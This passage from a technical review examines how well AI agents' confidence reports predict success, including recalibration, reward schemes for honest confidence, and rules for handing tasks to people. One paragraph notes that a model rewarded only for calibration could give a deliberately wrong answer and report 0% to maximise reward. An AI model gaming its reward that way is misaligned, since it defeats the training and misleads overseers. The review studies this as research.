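$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}},$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen to fit known outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding reviews.

That 0.01 is less impressive than it looks. GPT's reports hardly separated good patches from bad ones, so the fitted curve must be nearly flat, turning almost every report into roughly 35%. Most patches then fall in one group whose average confidence equals the base rate. The match is probably this close because the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks. On a hundred new tasks, chance alone would typically move the success rate about four points away from 35%. The corrected reviewer is much like reporter A and is little help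 in deciding which patches a person should check.

Combining estimates can also improve discrimination while worsening calibration. Kaddour and colleagues tested using the lower or the higher of the estimates made before and after the work. For GPT, the higher estimate gave the best AUROC of any method, 0.68, and the worst ECE, 0.44. The lower estimate improved the ECE to 0.32 but had an AUROC of only 0.57. If recalibration is possible, the higher estimate may be the better starting point, because a smooth correction can lower it without changing the ranking.

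Without such a correction, the reports did worse than a constant guess. Predicting the model's base rate for every patch would have given a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from any method, all from bug-finding reviews, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. However, a customer with a new kind of task may not know the base rate.

### What an agent can check

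Agents judge some kinds of work much better once it is finished. In the web-search experiment, Li and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.85 for confidence at the last step. The AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through the run and still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete.

For one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four unproductive searches. In the next step, it opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85% and soon to 95%. The answer was correct, but an operator who had stopped the run at 55% would not have received it.

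Li and colleagues attribute the weak early reports to such changes of direction. An early report concerns the agent's current search, which it may soon abandon. On BrowseComp, one of their question sets, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction. Agents changed direction less often on command-line tasks, where actions alter files and starting over is harder. Reports halfway through those tasks were more informative, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. The explanation fits these results, but the two kinds of task also differ in other ways.

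The high final score is probably due partly to the type of question. Once an agent has found Bartels, it can compare his life with each clue. A patch is harder to check because it has to pass tests that the agent never sees, and a wrong patch may look just like a right one. Although final confidence on the web-search tasks was good for ranking answers, it was still far too high on average to be used as a probability.

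If the chance to check matters, confidence should also depend on the tools an agent uses. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs programs that the agent writes. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools it was only instructed to use, and with tools it was trained to use. They measured the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, using only questions it got wrong in all three settings. The table shows two of the five question sets.

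| Questions and tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ), web search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024), code interpreter | 97% | 92% | 87% |

The other sets showed the same pattern. Xuan and colleagues argue that search results are noisy and make the model overconfident, but running a program gives a definite result that can expose a mistake. A search for a wrong answer will often find a page that seems to support it, while a faulty program may crash.

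The experiment doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because the search questions were about facts and the coding questions about mathematics. The model also started at 97% on the maths problems, so it had more room to fall than to rise. Overconfidence is the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it can shrink even as the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. On the general-knowledge questions, search and training raised accuracy from 16% to 43%. Even if the trained model had claimed certainty on every question, the gap would have been 57 points, compared with probably about 70 without tools. Search therefore seems to have narrowed the gap while making the model surer of its mistakes. This added confidence is a concern for anyone who relies on individual answers, because it makes the remaining errors harder to spot.

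### Hard tasks and bad runs

An agent may report low confidence because the task is hard or because this attempt is going badly. A single AUROC over many tasks doesn't separate these two reasons. Barkan and Kaddour each compared one attempt per task, so their results can't show how much the agents knew about the attempt itself.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier statistical predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.84 on new SWE-bench Verified tasks. A version that used only the problem statement reached 0.79. This second version can help someone choose tasks for an agent, but it gives every attempt at the same task the same score, so it can't distinguish the attempts that fail from those that succeed.

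An agent's confidence can also seem to predict failure when it only tracks how long the run has lasted. Agents that are stuck tend to go on for longer, so a high step number is itself a bad sign. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, examined recordings of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in simulated household chores, text adventures and online shopping. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, compared with 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46 for the model's own confidence before any special training. Hathidara therefore recommends comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step.

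Models have some ability to judge whether a particular run succeeded, at least once it is over. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of 100 command-line tasks 32 times. Qwen3.5-9B and other models then read the records and picked the attempt they judged most likely to have succeeded at each task. A random pick would succeed 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's picks succeeded 54% of the time, and those of GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model, 65%. Each choice was among attempts at the same task, so knowing which tasks are hard couldn't have helped.

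The small model could also be much worse at judging finished work than at forecasting. On one task, it predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts. After reading the records of those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes.

### Newer and stronger models

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these experiments, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. No rerun of Barkan's or Kaddour's full experiments on them seems to be public. Their self-assessment may not have improved along with their work. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every task. If a new version succeeds on 70% of the tasks instead of 35%, its overconfidence drops from 45 percentage points to 10, but its reports still don't help predict which tasks it will fail.

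Something similar appears in the forecasts Suvarna and colleagues collected before the work began. They used two sets of command-line tasks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, and measured success rates over 32 attempts per task.

| Model | TBLite: average forecast | TBLite: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: average forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
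| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

On TBLite, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. GLM's average forecast was higher than Qwen's, but it was less overconfident because it completed many more tasks. On one Terminal-Bench task, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, and GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. To compare self-assessment fairly, researchers would need to give each model tasks near its own limit of competence, so that their success rates were similar.

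All three models lowered their average forecasts on the harder set by almost as much as their success rates fell, so their overconfidence grew by only two or three points. Earlier chat models did worse, responding only weakly to difficulty on questions about life expectancy. But these are averages over whole sets, so we can infer little from them about individual tasks.

Even highly capable models can overestimate their chances on tasks beyond their ability. Khaitan and colleagues report that when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident about open conjectures, it repeatedly mistook a plausible way of reducing a problem for a proof. It gave itself a 90% chance on one conjecture, then reduced it to inequalities it couldn't prove. Kaddour's reviewers made a similar mistake when they trusted a patch because it looked sensible.

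Agents tend to overestimate how long they will take. *AgentTime* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, and then timed them in separate runs. The forecasts were too long in 83% of cases for Sol, 66% for Astra and 63% for Fable. An agent can therefore be overconfident about producing a correct result and underconfident about meeting a deadline. Someone who assumed that agents are always too optimistic, and lowered both confidence reports, would make the one about the deadline less accurate.

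## Can training or recalibration make the reports reliable near the limits of competence?

Ordinary training does little to reward a language model for accurately reporting its chances of being right. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so training on this score teaches the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that rewarding an answer in every case encourages models to make up facts, and Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, accept this as part of the explanation for overconfidence.

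A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $k/(1+k)$. The model should therefore decline to answer when that chance is below 50% with a one-point penalty, or below 75% with a three-point penalty.

The incentive to guess doesn't fully explain false confidence, because a model could guess and add that it is only 10% sure. The test doesn't score stated confidence, so the model gains nothing by reporting it accurately, and other parts of training may reward high confidence. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) cites evidence that reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, give higher scores to confident statements regardless of the answer's quality.

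Developers can correct the reports afterwards, take the estimate from a separate predictor, or change the training so that the figure counts.

### Recalibration from past outcomes

A developer can recalibrate an agent's reports with a fitted curve instead of a table of past success rates. Temperature scaling uses a curve with a single parameter, $T$:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}}, \qquad s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

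With $T = 2$, a report of 90% becomes 75% and a report of 99% becomes 91%. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the best score on the known outcomes.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, tried this on agents that answer questions by writing and running code. The table shows results for two of their question sets, GPQA (graduate-level science) and the much harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The bottom row shows results for a separate predictor.

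| Source of the confidence figure | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: AUROC | HLE: ECE | HLE: AUROC | HLE: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 | 0.531 |
| Token probabilities in the last step | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 | 0.561 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 | 0.278 |
| Predictor using the whole run | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 | 0.090 |

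On GPQA, temperature scaling removed two thirds of the calibration error but barely changed the AUROC. It applies an increasing curve, which keeps the reports in the same order, so they become no better at separating successes from failures. The small changes in AUROC probably arose because the researchers fitted separate curves to different parts of the data. The Platt scaling that Kaddour and colleagues applied to GPT's patch reviews had the same limitation.

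On HLE, the ECE was still 0.436 after temperature scaling. Judging by the Brier scores, the agents answered only about 10% of these questions correctly. In its usual form, temperature scaling pulls a report towards 50% but never past it, so no value of $T$ can turn 80% into 10%. It therefore fails on the tasks where the agent is furthest beyond its limit of competence. Platt scaling has a second parameter that can move such a report below 50%.

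Recalibration also needs many outcomes. If the true success rate for a given confidence report is 50%, 100 tasks with that report will estimate it only to within about ten percentage points. A table with ten levels of confidence would need about 1,000 tasks for that precision. A smooth curve needs fewer, because every outcome helps to fit the whole curve, but it may have the wrong shape. High success rates take especially many tasks to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time when it reports "99%" requires about 300 such tasks without a single failure.

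### Predictors that read the whole run

A recalibration curve based only on stated confidence assigns the same probability of success to any two tasks with the same report. Distinguishing them requires more information, which Zhang and colleagues take from the probabilities of all the tokens the agent writes during a run. They condense these probabilities into 48 figures. Some describe how the probabilities change from step to step, and others how much they vary within a step. The rest cover the first and last steps and the size of the run, such as its number of steps. A logistic model then weights each figure and converts the weighted sum into a probability of success.

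The version in the table drops figures that add little. Its AUROC on GPQA was 0.706, against 0.593 for the agent's own stated confidence, so the runs contained information that the agent's reports left out. In small samples of 100 to 400 runs on a set of factual questions, the simple model also made smaller errors than neural networks, and its results varied less.

The ECE of 0.031 on HLE is less impressive. If the base rate is about 10%, an agent that always reported 10% would match the predictor's Brier score of about 0.09. The predictor seems to have learned mainly that these questions are very hard.

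The predictor's correctness labels came from another language model, which agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, so they can't be used to verify a claim of 99% reliability. The method also works only where a service provides token probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a predictor fitted on one set of questions works on a second set. The table compares these transferred predictors with ones fitted on the second set.

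| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE: direct | ECE: transferred | AUROC: direct | AUROC: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | MATH500 (competition maths) | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
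| Seven sets together | GAIA (tasks for AI assistants) | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.686 | 0.647 |

The predictor carried over well from one set of factual questions to another. When it was fitted on MMLU-Pro and applied to HLE, it ranked the answers as well as a predictor fitted on HLE, but its probabilities were off by 50 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues class both MMLU-Pro and HLE as reasoning tasks, so a change of subject is unlikely to have caused the error. The predictor had probably learned from easier questions how often runs with particular features succeed, and runs with those features succeeded far less often on HLE.

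The predictor fitted on seven sets had the lowest ECE on GAIA, so they describe it as a possible "universal reliability layer". Its Brier score there was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

A predictor can also become less reliable when the agent changes. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, examined a system that monitors software-repair runs and stops each one once it is at least 95% confident of success or failure. Cao used almost 5,000 recorded runs by ten models and always tested the system on models it had not been fitted to. It transferred fairly evenly between most of them, but its confidence in success was about 14 points too high for GPT-5 mini, and its confidence in failure was about 11 points too high for Claude Opus 4.6, even after a correction for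 each model's base rate. Anyone relying on it would have accepted too many bad patches from GPT-5 mini and stopped too many good runs by Opus. Cao couldn't establish whether these errors also occur on other kinds of task.

### Rewarding accurate reports

A developer can instead train the agent itself to report better figures, by adding a proper scoring rule to the reward for correct work. Damani and colleagues did this in 2025 for single answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give their reward as

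$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is $q$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q^2 - (c-q)^2.$$

The best report is therefore $c = q$. The expected reward then grows with $q$, so the model also gains by answering well. Both parts of the reward are necessary, because a model rewarded only for calibration could give a deliberately wrong answer, report 0% and receive the highest possible reward, as Finlay and colleagues point out. With both parts, a model with a 10% chance of being right still gains slightly by guessing, but only if it reports low confidence. Its expected reward is 0.01 if it reports 10% and −0.63 if it reports 90%.

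Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with a reward of $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the model's stated confidence. This reward equals 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Reporting a confidence of 35% on every answer would have given 0.23, so the trained model did more than lower all its confidence reports.

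Wang, Luo and colleagues had less success when they applied the reward to Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems: the ECE fell, but the AUROC did not rise. On the harder of two test sets, accuracy was 39.1% lower but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower, so the model still reduced its confidence far too little on harder problems.

Wang, Luo and colleagues explain this by noting that, in reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the answers it produces during training. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its answers. They prove that, when a model chooses among a fixed set of confidence values, training pushes it towards or away from a value in proportion to how often it already uses that value. If 20% would be the right report but the model writes it once in a thousand answers, training will rarely reinforce it. The model can reduce its average error more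 easily by moving between the few high figures it already uses.

They therefore add a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer is given a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 60% of the answers are right, the target is 80% for the right ones and 30% for the wrong ones, so the average across all 50 is still 60%. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model is trained on low figures as often as high ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues report that this improved both calibration and discrimination for five versions of the reinforcement-learning method.

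Finlay and colleagues train a model to state its confidence twice, once before it reasons and once after it answers. The reward compares the first figure with the model's success rate over several attempts at the question, and the second with whether that particular answer was correct. On mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error (ECE) 52.5% lower than that of the best method that trains a single figure. It also had the lowest ECE on two sets of questions unlike its training data.

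They argue that an individual result is the wrong target for an early confidence figure. In principle, though, a squared-error reward has the same optimum whether the target is an individual result or the success rate over several attempts, because individual results average out to the success rate. Pooling several attempts probably helps because it gives a steadier training signal. For a question that the model solves half the time, the target is randomly 0 or 1 if each attempt counts alone, but near 0.5 if the attempts are pooled.

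### Feedback from the end of a long task

On a long task, an agent has to make many reports before anyone knows the outcome. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In each round of training, the agent attempts four tasks six times each. At every step it writes an action and its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. Each step is scored against the attempt's final outcome, $Y$, so a step with confidence $c$ earns $1-(c-Y)^2$. The agent also still gets a reward for completing the task.

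Four versions of this reward, each with a small bonus, cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. The ECE did not improve in a control version that rewarded the agent only for completing tasks and writing its confidence in the right format.

Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Reporting 5.7% at every step would give an ECE close to zero and a Brier score of 0.054, compared with the trained agents' Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054. On the first three steps of each attempt, where the base rate was 20%, the agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157, while always reporting 20% would score 0.16. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey warn more generally in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty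 Quantification* that step-by-step reports can do well on standard measures even when their figures are badly scaled as probabilities.

The trained agents did become better at ranking. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56–66% belonged to attempts that succeeded, up from 49% before training.

None of the four rewards was strictly a proper scoring rule, because the extra bonuses can shift the best report. To stop the agent from defaulting to 0% or 100%, Hathidara added a bonus of $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$ to one of them, which is largest when the reported confidence $c$ is 50%. If the true chance of success is $p$, the best report under the combined reward is about $0.14 + 0.71p$, so the agent should report 14% even on a task it has no chance of completing. The agent with this bonus had an ECE of 0.115, compared with 0.054 for a version with a different bonus. The difference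 between 14% and 0% could matter to someone deciding whether to let an agent continue beyond its limit of competence.

The training mostly taught the agent which tasks it would fail. Before training, the agent's most likely report on the first step was 50% for every task in a sample of 64. Afterwards, its first reports had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, no trained version told them apart significantly better than the untrained agent in the first three steps.

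The method makes it easier for the agent to learn which tasks it is likely to succeed at than which attempts at a task will succeed. If all six attempts at a task fail, every step trains the agent to be less confident in that task. Only tasks with both successes and failures can teach it to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, and each before-and-after comparison in ALFWorld relied on just 7 to 13 such tasks. In a second environment, a set of text adventures called TextWorld, the trained agent got better at distinguishing attempts at the same task. The improvement was largest at the first step and disappeared when Hathidara included all steps.

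Hathidara also compared six scoring formulas on recorded runs of an online-shopping agent. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.88, too close to show that any one was better. One formula used the absolute difference between report and outcome, an improper rule because it rewards exaggeration, and it did about as well as the Brier score. But AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so exaggeration that preserves the order doesn't change it. This result is therefore no reason to prefer an improper rule when people need probabilities.

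### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Suppose an agent gives each of 100 tasks an 80% chance of success and succeeds at 80 of them. Ten of the tasks are of an unfamiliar kind, and it succeeds at only three of those. It therefore succeeds at 77 of the other 90, or 86%. The reports are calibrated over the whole group but 50 percentage points too high on the unfamiliar tasks. If half of the tasks it later rates at 80% are unfamiliar, and its success rate on each kind stays the same, it will succeed at about 58% of them.

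Recalibration can't prevent this, because the curve is fitted to the old mixture of tasks. Training with a proper scoring rule has the same weakness. On the training tasks, the model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. On other tasks, its reports depend on how it generalizes, which the rule doesn't determine.

Yax and colleagues trained ten small open-weight models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to choose the right option. A classifier that read each model's activations produced the estimate. They split the questions by topic, so a model might train on some medical specialties and be tested on another, such as ophthalmology. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for the figures that untrained models wrote and 0.73 for the trained estimates, although the comparison is imperfect because only the trained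 estimates came from a classifier.

They then asked whether the trained estimates followed accuracy or consistency, the degree to which a model concentrates its probability on one option. For a question with $M$ options,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, its accuracy on that question is only 0.01.

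On the maths questions, where the test topics were close to the training topics, the confidence of the model Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On the medical questions, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was often highly confident on medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never put its chances of being right below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

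Models that had learned to track their accuracy on maths went back to tracking consistency on questions about science or medicine. Across all questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the estimates matched consistency. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect how settled its answer is on any subject, but has to learn from results how often it is right on each one.

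Consistency remains a useful guide where a model is usually right, because the answers it repeats are mostly correct. Beyond the limit of its competence, the model may repeat the same wrong answer. The study covers only small models answering without written reasoning or tools, so it is unclear how far the pattern applies to an agent that can test its work. A failed test could give the agent evidence against an answer it would otherwise repeat every time.

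### Persuasive evidence and hidden facts

Extra information can make an agent more willing to answer a question that nobody can answer reliably. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. A model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time with no market data and 54.0% of the time with a full panel of genuine market indicators.

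In a separate experiment, Aggarwal replaced every figure on the panel with an invented one. The models answered 24.5% of the time with no panel, 36.8% with the invented panel and 37.6% with a real one. The panel's professional appearance seems to have mattered more than its information. The effect varied between models. Four never answered with any panel, and three answered regardless of the panel.

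This behaviour differs from overconfidence. A model that answers "52%" has given a reasonable forecast, yet Aggarwal counts it as committing to an answer. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count as commitments, the 54.0% figure falls to 7.5%. The stated probabilities barely changed as the evidence grew, so a calibration check alone could miss the change in behaviour.

Training reduced the problem, but the improvement was fragile. Aggarwal trained a small model to decline unpredictable questions, using 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The model then declined all the original share-price questions and also did well on cryptocurrency prices, sport and weather. The training stopped working when the required format left no room for written reasoning. In one run with a variant of the training recipe, the model answered all 48 unpredictable questions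 and gave a probability for each.

Joshi tested confidence in a version of chess in which a player can secretly make another piece royal, and the opponent wins by capturing it. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely each of several enemy pieces was to be royal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated more than 50% likely to be royal, and one of them was. Four other set-ups, using GPT-5 mini and two stronger Gemini models, were right between 14% and 50% of the time, though each made only 8 to 24 such captures.

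Captures aren't a fair sample of the model's beliefs, because players often take a piece that is exposed, and an exposed piece is less likely to be the royal one. But Flash-Lite also did worse than a uniform guess when Joshi scored its beliefs on every turn after the early moves. None of the predictors Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess, so Flash-Lite's failure to find the piece is understandable, but it should not have reported high confidence with so little evidence.

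Flash-Lite was already badly calibrated on ordinary questions, with an average gap of 34 points on ConfidenceBench, but a correction based on that test would not have been enough in this game. It would have lowered a report of 90% to 56%, and even the captures Flash-Lite made with more than 50% confidence were right less than 2% of the time.

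## When should an agent stop, ask or hand over?

An agent should hand a task over when finishing it alone would cost more, on average, than the handover. Suppose a failure costs $F$ more than a success, and passing the task to someone who is certain to complete it costs $H$. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, continuing costs $(1-p)F$ on average, so it should continue only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{H}{F}.$$

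With $H = 10$ and $F = 100$, the threshold is 0.9, so an agent that reports 92% confidence will continue. If it succeeds at only 70% of such tasks, the average loss from continuing is 30, three times the loss from a handover.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimises expected loss if the reports are calibrated. It also shows that a constant bias in the reports has the same effect as moving the threshold. For example, an agent that overstates its chance of success by 22 points and applies a 90% threshold hands over only when its true chance is below 68%.

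The loss from a wrong decision is $F$ times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, which is 100 × 0.2 = 20 in the example. Small errors near the threshold therefore cause little loss, and errors that don't cross it cause none. For example, an agent that reports 99% and succeeds 93% of the time is overconfident but still makes the right decision.

### When the helper may fail too

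The person or stronger model that takes over may also fail at the task. If this helper succeeds with probability $q$, the expected loss from a handover is $H + (1-q)F$, and the agent should continue only if $p > q - H/F$. If the helper succeeds 95% of the time, the threshold in the example drops from 0.90 to 0.85.

The right $q$ is the helper's success rate on the tasks it would receive, which may be much lower than its overall rate. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) gave 257 short Python tasks to a small coding model and a larger one. The larger model solved 81% of all the tasks but only 56% of those the small one failed. It also failed the other 43 of those, so handing them over would have added cost without solving any of them.

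For tasks like these, it may be best to stop. Suppose leaving the work undone causes a loss of 40, because the customer goes without it but nothing breaks. An agent with a 30% chance of success has an expected loss of 70 if it continues. If the helper succeeds 80% of the time, handing over has an expected loss of 30, so the agent should hand over. If the helper succeeds only half the time, that loss rises to 60 and the agent should stop.

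An agent can also ask a question and keep the task. If the question takes 2 units of someone's time and the agent would continue whatever the answer, asking is worthwhile when the answer raises the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points.

### Decisions during a task

An agent that is unsure at the start doesn't have to decide at once, because a few more steps may show whether it is on the right track. Mathematicians call this an optimal-stopping problem. Shaikh applies it to a small model that can pass its work to a larger one at any point. Let $p_t$ be the model's estimate after step $t$ that its finished answer would be correct, and let $c$ be the cost of each further step. At the last step, $T$, the lowest expected cost is

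$$V_T(p) = \min\{\,H + (1-q)F,\;\; (1-p)F\,\},$$

and at every earlier step it is

$$V_t(p) = \min\{\,H + (1-q)F,\;\; c + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(p_{t+1}) \mid p_t = p]\,\}.$$

The left-hand option is to hand over now. The right-hand option is to finish if this is the last step, or otherwise to pay for one more step and then choose again. A computer can solve these equations backwards from the last step. Shaikh proves that under the best policy, each step has a threshold and the agent hands over whenever the estimate falls below it. The threshold at the last step is $q - H/F$, as before.

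The earlier thresholds can be much lower. In one simulation, the small model took 40 steps and succeeded 60% of the time, the larger one succeeded 90% of the time, and the costs were $F = 1$, $H = 0.15$ and $c = 0.002$. The best threshold rose gradually from 0.02 to 0.08, then jumped to 0.75 at the last step. A small model that estimates a 30% chance of success should therefore hand over at the last step but carry on if it is only halfway through, because $c$ is small and another step may show whether it will succeed.

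A simpler rule compares handing over now with finishing the whole task, and ignores the option of deciding later. Under this rule, the smaller model in the simulation handed over 68% of tasks, most of them after a single step, and 93.4% of final answers were correct. With the optimal thresholds, it handed over only 40%, and 96.0% of final answers were correct, at a lower cost. Both accuracy figures exceed the larger model's 90% only because the simulation assumes that the larger model does equally well on easy and hard tasks. When Shaikh raised the cost of a step tenfold, the best threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, which means the smaller model should hand over almost immediately.

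The proof assumes that the evidence at every step is equally informative and, given the eventual outcome, independent of the evidence at other steps. Shaikh accepts that this is false for real language models. The model also assumes that a step uses only computing time, whereas an agent's next step might delete a customer's files. Waiting for more evidence is much less attractive if a step can do lasting damage, or if the helper needs time to take over, as a driver does after a transition demand.

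Waiting also has no value if the evidence is uninformative. Kaddour and colleagues tested software agents whose mid-task reports barely distinguished successful runs from failing ones. With reports like those, an agent might as well decide at the start.

Shaikh's test on the real coding models used a single threshold of 0.5, so it didn't test the changing thresholds. A statistical model estimated the chance of success from the small model's token probabilities, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. The system handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 75%, compared with 62% for the small model alone. Shaikh reports that this took no more computation than the small model alone, but the comparison counts tokens from both models equally, even though each token from the larger model takes more computation because that model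 has more than four times as many parameters.

Confident errors are the main danger for any such rule. In the simulation, Shaikh gave some of the failing runs the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of the failing runs looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, yet the system handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%.

### Thresholds from past data

The formulas above need a calibrated probability. Conformal prediction methods can bound an error rate without one by using past cases to choose the threshold. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots. A language model scores the possible next actions, and the robot asks a person when the scores don't identify a single choice.

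The standard method starts with $n$ past cases in which the right action is known. For each case, it computes a score $s_i$, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold. In a new case, the robot keeps every action whose score is no higher than the threshold. The right action is then among those it keeps with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

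With 99 past cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 20%. Suppose someone asks it for a cup, and the model gives 55% to the red cup, 35% to the blue one and 10% to the glass one. Two cups remain, so the robot asks which to bring. If the model had given 85% to the red cup, only that one would have remained and the robot would have fetched it.

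The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly inflated, because it accounts for how often the model gave the right action a low probability in past cases. A model that is poor at telling right actions from wrong ones will instead leave more actions to choose from and ask more questions.

The 10% limit applies to all cases together, including those in which the robot asks. If it acts alone in only 40% of cases, up to a quarter of those actions could be wrong. As with recalibrated reports, the errors may also cluster in unfamiliar tasks.

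The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones. More exactly, if the new case's score is pooled with the past scores, each score in the pool must be equally likely to be the new one. A robot that learned its threshold in a kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop.

Scoring every possible action is practical for three cups but not for a coding agent that could write almost anything. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, use a related method, called Learn-Then-Test, that avoids this. They run a small model on a local device, with a larger one available over a network. One threshold determines when the small model stops reasoning, and another determines how uncertain it must be about its chosen action before the larger model takes over that step. (They tune the two together because long reasoning can make the small model surer of a bad action,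 which would suppress the handover.)

They try many pairs of thresholds on past tasks and keep only those that pass a statistical test for both a minimum average success rate and a maximum share of steps handed over. If new tasks come from the same distribution, the chosen pair meets both requirements with probability at least 90%. The test has to be strict because the best of many pairs may have done well by luck. In the programming experiment, with 45 candidate pairs and about 154 calibration tasks, a pair would need a success rate of roughly 80% on those tasks to pass the test for a 69% minimum.

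If no pair passes, the small model handles every task. Farzaneh and Simeone call this default conservative because it never exceeds the limit on handovers. But it drops the minimum success rate requirement just when the tests have found no safe setting. Where failures are serious, the default should be to hand everything over.

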